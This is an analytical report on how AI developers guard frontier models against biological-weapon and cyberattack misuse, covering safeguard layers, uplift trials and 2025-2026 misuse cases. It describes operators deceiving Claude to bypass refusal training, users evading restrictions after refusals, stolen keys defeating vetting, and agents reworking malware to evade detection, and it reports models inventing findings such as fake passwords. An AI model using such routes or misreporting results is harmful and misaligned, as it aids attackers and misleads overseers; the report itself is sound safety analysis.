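A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards stop people from using them. Until the spring of 2025, developers made the first argument about biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes how four companies then switched to the second. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI announced in August that Grok 4, released in July, also needed safeguards.

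The companies said that these models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They could no longer rule out this ability, but they had not shown that the models had it. The blog had already argued that the companies' earlier claims of harmlessness went beyond their own test results, so the new warnings may partly reflect greater candour rather than a sudden jump in ability.

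The change also altered what a company has to prove. A model that can't help with a weapon still can't if its filter fails for a weekend or a thief copies its weights. A company that relies on safeguards has to show that its filter works all the time and that its weights are secure. AI Lab Watch judged in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence about their filters, that DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing, and that xAI's claims were dubious. These judgments are based on public documents, so they reflect disclosure as well as safety, and they predate the 2026 models.

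### How each layer works

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) groups current practice into five kinds of measure. Developers can filter the training data, train the finished model to behave differently, monitor its use, control who has access, and test it before release. Test results guide the other four measures. All five rely on keeping the model's weights secure, because theft of the weights would undo most of them.

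The first safeguard is **training-data filtering**. A language model learns from a huge collection of text, and developers can remove documents on, say, how to make pathogens more dangerous before training. A jailbreak can't draw out knowledge the model never acquired, and the model still lacks that knowledge if someone steals its weights. However, the model may work out missing facts from what it did learn, or find them on the web if it has a search tool. Developers also have to decide in advance which texts are dangerous, and many papers on disease are useful to vaccine researchers too.

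**Refusal training** takes place after the model has learned to write. Developers give it examples of dangerous requests and reward it for declining them, until it tends to decline similar ones. The model keeps the dangerous knowledge but learns a habit of not sharing it. An unusual prompt can sometimes bypass the habit, and someone with the weights can train it away. xAI said that its models refused nearly all harmful requests even without filters, answering 1 per cent when testers used a jailbreak. AI Lab Watch found that the model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin, but said xAI might have chosen to refuse a narrower range of requests.

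**Classifiers** are separate from the model, so a prompt that fools the model does not necessarily fool them. In Anthropic's 2024 design, classifiers check both the user's request and the model's answer. They score the answer again as each new piece of text appears, so the system can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Developers can retrain a classifier against a new jailbreak much faster than they can retrain a frontier model.

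**Account monitoring** happens after the model has responded. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, with human reviewers for difficult cases. These checks can take longer because no user is waiting for a reply. They can also reveal patterns across many conversations that no single conversation would show. Monitoring may come too late to stop one dangerous answer, but it makes repeated attempts riskier for the user and supplies new examples for the classifiers.

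**Access control** depends on who the user is. Anthropic's 2024 plan was to vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and to relax some safeguards for those who passed. A vaccine laboratory can then ask questions that a classifier would block from a stranger. The vetting has to make up for the missing filter, so a mistake in vetting can do more damage than a classifier's mistake on a single request.

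**Protecting the weights** looks more like ordinary corporate security. Anthropic's 2024 plans included requiring several people to authorise access, granting it only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. By the end of November 2026, the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

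The companies differ most over whom this layer should stop. RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. AI Lab Watch considered SL3 right for 2025 models, because criminals might steal and publish the weights, and thought only SL5 would give assurance against states. At the time, DeepMind claimed SL2, Anthropic claimed protection against organised cybercriminals and corporate spies, and OpenAI did not say whom it could keep out. Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 to the whole industry for models that cross its thresholds for new weapons and automated research, but does not promise to reach that level alone.

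In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. AI Lab Watch replied that outsiders can hack an insider's account, so a company that is vulnerable to insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The reply seems strong. Stolen weights can also end up on the internet, which would give many people the unguarded access that Anthropic was worried about.

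### One model under two sets of restrictions

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had the safeguards lifted in some areas and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The group got access through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government.

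Someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it, so a model that couldn't find flaws would be safer but less useful to the people who protect hospitals and banks. Anthropic leaves this skill in the model and restricts its use, so the company can give vetted defenders trusted access and everyone else the same model with more limits.

Fable 5's main extra protection is a set of cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides requests into harmless, ambiguous and clearly harmful ones. A request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it could come from an attacker or a defender, while a request to link several exploits into an attack is clearly harmful. The classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, and also some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin.

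The margin gives the classifiers room for error. If a user words a request so that the classifiers rate it as slightly safer than it is, that small error could let through something dangerous without a margin. With one, any answer the user gets is probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak may still reach one harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak would bypass the margin altogether, but at the end of June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so more requests from people doing ordinary work are blocked. Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

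When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The marginal risk is small because Opus 4.8 is already on general release, so an attacker gains little from its reply. A legitimate user loses some quality but usually still gets an answer. Blocking too much therefore does less harm, which makes a wide safety margin easier to accept.

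Anthropic kept the arrangement in November. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Fable now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic counted about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with the previous Fable and that Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. It also reports that business customers who have not gone through the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. The product, rather than vetting, limits what these customers can do with the model.

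Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique offensive abilities applies to the model with its safeguards on. The abilities are still in the weights, so a sufficiently broad jailbreak would give a member of the public something close to Mythos, and anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

### What several layers add up to

Anthropic calls its combination of safeguards "defense in depth", and accepts that each one is imperfect. How much protection the combination gives depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose that three layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, one request in ten gets past the first layer, one in ten of those gets past the second, and one in ten of the remainder gets past the third:

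0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that all three share a blind spot, such as requests in a rare code, and that 2 per cent of dangerous requests fall into it. Every one of those gets through. Each layer still misses 10 per cent in total, so it misses 8 of the remaining 98 per cent, or about 8.2 per cent of them. If those other failures are independent, the combined miss rate is:

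0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 × 0.082 × 0.082 ≈ 0.0205, or about 2.05 per cent

That is about twenty times the miss rate of independent layers, although each layer performs just as well when tested alone. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would still leave a combined miss rate of just over 2 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for four independent layers.

Real attackers make the difference larger because they don't choose their requests at random. Someone who discovers the rare code will use it for every request, and the layers will miss all of them. Even if independent layers together miss only 0.1 per cent of dangerous requests, an attacker who sends 1,000 different ones has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, unless the developer closes the account first.

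A developer gains more from layers that work in different ways than from several copies of one good filter. Refusal training and classifiers both depend on the wording of a request, so the same disguise may fool both, especially if the company trained them on the same examples. Account monitoring can cover weeks of behaviour, vetting assesses the person, and training-data filtering doesn't depend on the request at all. None of these layers is fully independent, since one company decides what counts as dangerous for all of them, and a threat its staff never thought of may get past every layer.

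### Deciding that the safeguards are enough

For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither company says how often safeguards can fail and still meet its standard, so each has to judge from attempts to break its own safeguards.

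Companies hire people to attack their safeguards, known as red-teaming, and offer rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who find a way through. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, after the company's own comparison of an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Outperforming a few hundred volunteers is easier than withstanding a state's full-time team, and the company gave defending against such teams as the longer-term reason for the work.

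At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

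Outside reviewers can add detail and challenge a developer's interpretation. In its review of the August report, METR replaced a general statement that acceleration was below two with a figure of 1.97, and openly disagreed about what that meant. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's text, and METR could review only what the company chose to share. Amodei has since called for laws that would require independent testing of frontier models and, as Mathur reports, let regulators block their release, training or internal use if the risks were unacceptable.

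## Biological and chemical weapons

All three companies compared in the previous section set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and in 2025 four developers began to rely on safeguards for biological risks. The size of the possible harm explains much of this. The argument for strict limits rests mostly on biology because a contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, so one release can reach people on other continents. Righetti's figure of about 2.5 million deaths from an engineered epidemic reflects that spread. A chemical agent does not multiply, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and release more of it. The nerve gas that Aum Shinrikyo released in the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

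### What an attacker has to get through

An attack of this kind has several stages, and it can fail at each of them. In general terms they look like this:

| Stage | What it mostly takes | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent and a plan | Scientific knowledge | Literature drawn together from many fields, and a comparison of options |
| Getting materials and equipment | Money, suppliers, a plausible reason to buy | Planning and paperwork, but no materials |
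| Making the agent | Hands-on laboratory skill | Instructions, and advice when something fails |
| Checking that it works | Skill, equipment, somewhere safe to test | Help in reading the results |
| Producing enough and releasing it | Engineering, practice, secrecy | Planning |

Biologists call much of the hands-on part of laboratory work "tacit knowledge", meaning what people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. A researcher has to work out why one delicate experiment failed and what to change in the next. A text model is least able to do this part of the work, but it can still help with some of it. For example, someone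 who photographs a failed experiment and asks what went wrong gets a little of the help a supervisor would give.

An attacker who makes a known agent is repeating work that others have done. A new agent also requires research that few people could do. Software can already speed up the design stage. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a drug-discovery system that researchers ran in reverse listed 40,000 molecules it predicted to be toxic in six hours. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete virus genomes, 16 of which worked. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these viruses infect bacteria, not people. In both cases skilled people used specialised tools. A list of molecules is also far from a weapon, because someone still has to make each substance and test the prediction.

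### Plans and written tests

The early experiments tested only planning. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had teams plan a large biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Both groups did slightly better with GPT-4, and the biologists gained more than the students, but the gains were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The models in both studies were far weaker than today's, so the results are now of historical interest.

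Within a year or so, models had overtaken experts on written tests. The best known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, was written by the non-profit SecureBio and has 322 hard questions about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent by themselves.

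In a study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the company Scale AI, and colleagues, novices who used a model on the same test scored 28 per cent. That was higher than the experts' score but only about half what the best models scored alone, though the models in the two comparisons were not all the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that across the study's eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

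That is a large uplift, but a model's answer is often all that a computer-based task requires, while in a laboratory the person who receives the answer still has to carry it out.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices.

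Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, in the general use of language models. They received goals without instructions and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

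The main outcome was success in all three of the central tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without. Both rates were far below what anyone had expected:

| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| The team's assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

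There were too few successes for the comparison to show much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with these success rates had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a 95 per cent chance of detection in such experiments.

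The results for individual tasks were slightly different. In growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was larger, 79.7 per cent against 62.5, and statistically significant. This comparison is weaker, though, because people who drop out differ from people who stay. When the team broke the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

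After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes 1, meaning no effect, although they put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold uplift on such a task as an example of one that would matter for safety, and that is well above the range. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise concludes only that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

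Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better in the cell culture task.

The trial also left out large parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, so their absolute success rates are higher than an attacker's would be. The trial did not test whether AI would help more or less with the missing parts.

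### Why the beginners failed

One reading of the trial is that text cannot teach laboratory skill, in which case better models would not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested this reading against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them by hand.

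According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials were in a position to finish the task, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. In their last attempts, 27 of the others used the wrong pieces and four used the wrong method, often because a model had given them bad advice. The original analysis counted 56 people as having made the right choice because they had asked for the right pieces, but many had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. That put the success rate after the right choice at 21 per cent, which made the bench work look like the obstacle.

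Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 per cent an upper figure, because people who worked out the right approach were probably better at laboratory work too, and those who got it wrong might have failed in the lab anyway. Even so, a good part of the failure seems to have come from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models had done much worse on badly worded questions, which beginners tend to ask.

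Nobody has shown that these better answers lead to better laboratory work. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

### What Anthropic found in its strongest model

The most detailed public evidence on a 2026 model comes from the company that sells it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, reports the results of the company's pre-release tests. It uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

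Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on the virology test, against 22 per cent for experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, for which the company's warning mark is 0.80. It scored below even the lower warning mark on a test of whether it could get orders for dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening.

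CB-2, which depends on whether a model can replace rare specialists, was much harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also wrote that without its safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that world-class expertise might now be replaceable in a few areas.

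The strongest sign came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a person skilled in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

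The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The pairs did it in the equivalent of two working days, so the average estimate implies a speed-up of about 36 times.

The result is consistent with Anthropic's inference that access to Mythos 5 erased the specialists' advantage. But no pair worked without the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been on this task. If the ranking of the six pairs had been pure chance, generalists would have taken the first two places one time in five. The speed-up is based on the graders' guess, not a measurement, of how long people would have needed. The pairs also produced only plans on paper, and each had help from an AI expert, which many attackers would lack. The exercise therefore does not prove that a generalist can build a weapon, but there is still a real possibility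 that the model supplies some of what a world-leading specialist would.

Other tests dealt with weapons directly and used an earlier version of the model without its refusal training. In one, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, wrote attack plans. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but the least in obtaining and producing the agent, where materials and lab skills matter most. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did better and mostly rated its help as moderate. Their plans looked plausible on paper but had unsolved problems of physics and scale.

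Reviewers also reported that the model made arithmetic errors, preferred complicated designs and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones. Sometimes it noticed a flaw in a plan and continued anyway. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for deciding against CB-2. Anthropic also expected performance on well-structured tests to overstate what the model could do in practice.

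All of this evidence comes from small numbers of people whom Anthropic recruited or hired to judge a model it wanted to sell. The findings are not especially flattering to the model, which makes them more credible. But with three chemists in a comparison group, one unusually good or bad participant can change the result.

### A threshold with new wording

Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold shortly before it launched Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift and still fall short of the new threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification,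 according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

A model that "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" would seem to meet a threshold of being able to "significantly help" them. Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that replacing rare experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. Even without replacing experts, a model could make existing ones much faster or help a team avoid the mistakes that usually cause such projects to fail.

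The change had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic still used classifiers to block ordinary users of Fable 5 from using it for advanced biology research. However, the company thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It judged the catastrophic risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model.

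Anthropic has reached the same verdict on later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1, not CB-2. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Novices, experts and the people in between

Beginners in the Active Site trial gained little from AI, while experts in Anthropic's exercises gained a good deal. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. The trial tested whether AI increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, and the exercises tested how much further and faster AI could take people who already could. Anthropic's chemists also found that the model gave more help to users who knew more, since they asked better questions and caught its errors.

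A small uplift for beginners is therefore weak evidence about the uplift for experts, and the same ratio can add very different amounts of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 beginners each have a one in 10,000 chance of success and 10 experts each have a one in 20 chance. We would expect 0.1 successes from the beginners and 0.5 from the experts. If AI makes everyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it adds 0.04 expected successes among the beginners and 0.2 among the experts. The experts account for five times as much added risk as the beginners, although there are 100 times as many beginners.

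Researchers have barely studied the large group of people whose skills fall between those of a beginner and a world-class specialist, including biology graduates with a year or two in a laboratory and trained biologists working outside their own field. Righetti attributes most of today's risk to people with laboratory doctorates, but experiments on such people have mostly tested planning rather than laboratory work. According to Hong and colleagues, hands-on studies before the Active Site trial were rare, and were either very short or had ten participants or fewer.

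No trial imitates an organised group either. A sect or militia with money could hire people, divide the work and keep trying for years. No public study covers state programmes. The public knows even less about chemistry than about biology, because the main evidence on Mythos 5 comes from expert reviewers and a trial with ten chemists, none of whom made anything.

The known cases of suspicious use involve trained people more than amateurs. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, some of these users got around the restrictions after Claude refused their requests. One group was planning experiments on how a dangerous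 bird flu virus might adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the cases do not show that anyone meant to build a weapon. They do suggest that classifiers have the most difficulty with requests from professionals, which look much the same whatever their purpose.

### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics argue that a lack of information never held attackers back. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, says in the same Digi24 article that AI amplifies the expertise of organisations with laboratories but does not remove the need for it. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing defences sufficient. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started its own weapons project or made or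 released a pathogen. Police in India investigated a suspected plot last year in which a doctor and others had asked chatbots about ricin, a poison, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological weapons, made before the subway attack, killed nobody, despite the sect's money and scientifically trained members. This gives the sceptics some support, but it also supports people who worry about AI. The sect failed partly because its members lacked the right knowledge and could not tell what had gone wrong, and a patient adviser might have helped with some of this.

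Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than sceptics suppose, at least for some steps. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells in a few weeks, though the organisers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This weakens the argument that tacit knowledge keeps beginners out, but it also means that AI adds less risk, since the internet was enough.

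The usual objection to the trial is that results from mid-2025 models are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and the reanalysis of the transcripts solidly supports the objection for one kind of task. The objection is less convincing when it relies on test scores. The 2025 models already outscored virologists on written tests, but their users did no better on the trial's main outcome, so higher scores in 2026 do not show that users of newer models would do better.

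The sceptics' best argument is that a chatbot's answers cannot replace restricted ingredients. The United States is also tightening access to materials with new rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to a report in the journal Science listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. But Hindustan Times notes that some toolkits for growing proteins and viruses cost a few hundred dollars online. Scarce materials are also less of an obstacle to a state or a working laboratory than to an individual. RAND's researchers count screening as one of several layers of defence, along with deterrence and limits on access.

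Trials cannot measure how many people intend to carry out a biological or chemical attack. Very few people want to kill at random on a large scale, and fewer still are also competent biologists. But an estimate of the risk has to cover every country for as long as a model is available, and with a contagious agent one competent attacker may be enough.

Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models would show whether beginners now gain more. Adding a third group, of people with some laboratory training, would begin to fill the gap in evidence on people between beginners and experts. METR notes that such careful studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. Two new models came out during the first trial's eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the last session.

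## Cyberattacks by states and criminals

Most cyberattacks involve no laboratory work, so a model that can run commands can carry out parts of an attack itself. Hackers have already misused models in real operations, so researchers can study those cases as well as trials with volunteers.

### How a model helps, and when the damage becomes catastrophic

An intruder usually studies the target, finds a way in, moves from one machine to others, and then copies, encrypts or destroys data. The way in may be a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an intruder can use. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about.

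A model can supply skill that an attacker lacks, which raises the chance of success. It can also let one person attack many targets at once. It can speed up each step of an attack, so defenders have less time to notice it.

Most cybercrime is theft or extortion and falls far short of catastrophe. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, advises its members to start from the worst cases, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and to study precedents such as NotPetya. NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world in 2017. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, ten times the figure in California's law but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's framework.

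NotPetya did so much damage because it spread by itself and made data unrecoverable. An attack could also become catastrophic by cutting off an essential service, such as electricity or payments. A bank can usually keep operating after criminals copy its records, but it may not if they wipe the records and the backups.

According to the Forum, most developers' thresholds cover models that can significantly help people with little expertise or carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The thresholds generally don't address skilled state groups, though the Forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm. It also leaves open whether the greater danger is many newly capable beginners or one group that AI helps to mount a single very large attack.

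### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of misuse. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It named the group GTG-1002 and said that the Chinese state sponsored it.

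The operators chose the targets, and their software passed tasks to many copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The operators approved the main decisions, such as when to use an exploit and which data to take. They had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so its refusal training did not stop them. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the operators, and it then banned their accounts over about ten days.

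Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the result. In both examples, people accounted for at most about a seventh of the working time.

Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was this autonomous. Anthropic inferred the share from the speed and volume of requests, but did not publish the count. It also published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own records, and it did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. The percentage covers only tactical work, not choosing the targets or building the software that directed the attack.

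Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. It also reported that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. The case shows that a model can do most of the routine work of an intrusion. It gives little evidence of how much the model added to the group's abilities, because Anthropic could not observe how many of the 30 targets the same well-funded group would have broken into without a model.

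### The cases of 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers a larger collection of cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes several operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to release it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another operation, an affiliate went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

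A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then attacked around thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased version of Claude. He failed, but his attempt shows that criminals may try to steal access to restricted models.

A French-speaking hacker, acting alone for a political cause, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. He used access keys he had stolen from paying customers of AI companies and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. Stolen keys weaken vetting and account monitoring because the attacker's activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

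States also appear in the collection. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights a Russian-aligned espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. This case is easier to corroborate than GTG-1002 because Anthropic published technical indicators for it, Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft had described one of the methods in July. In a separate operation, a Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates used Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

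Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases partly support this, since one person or a few students did work that once needed a team. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical, and ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these operations. In a broader study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3 per cent of these accounts used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, and it cannot show how many would have made the tools without AI.

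None of the 2026 operations caused a catastrophe, and most resulted in theft. The one that most clearly involved physical equipment was against an energy company, where the criminals claimed they could remotely change the current in customers' home electric vehicle chargers.

Anthropic also says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5's safeguards may partly explain this, but the model was publicly available for less than three months of the period, and attackers may have gone undetected.

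### Tests of what the strongest models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it. The model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

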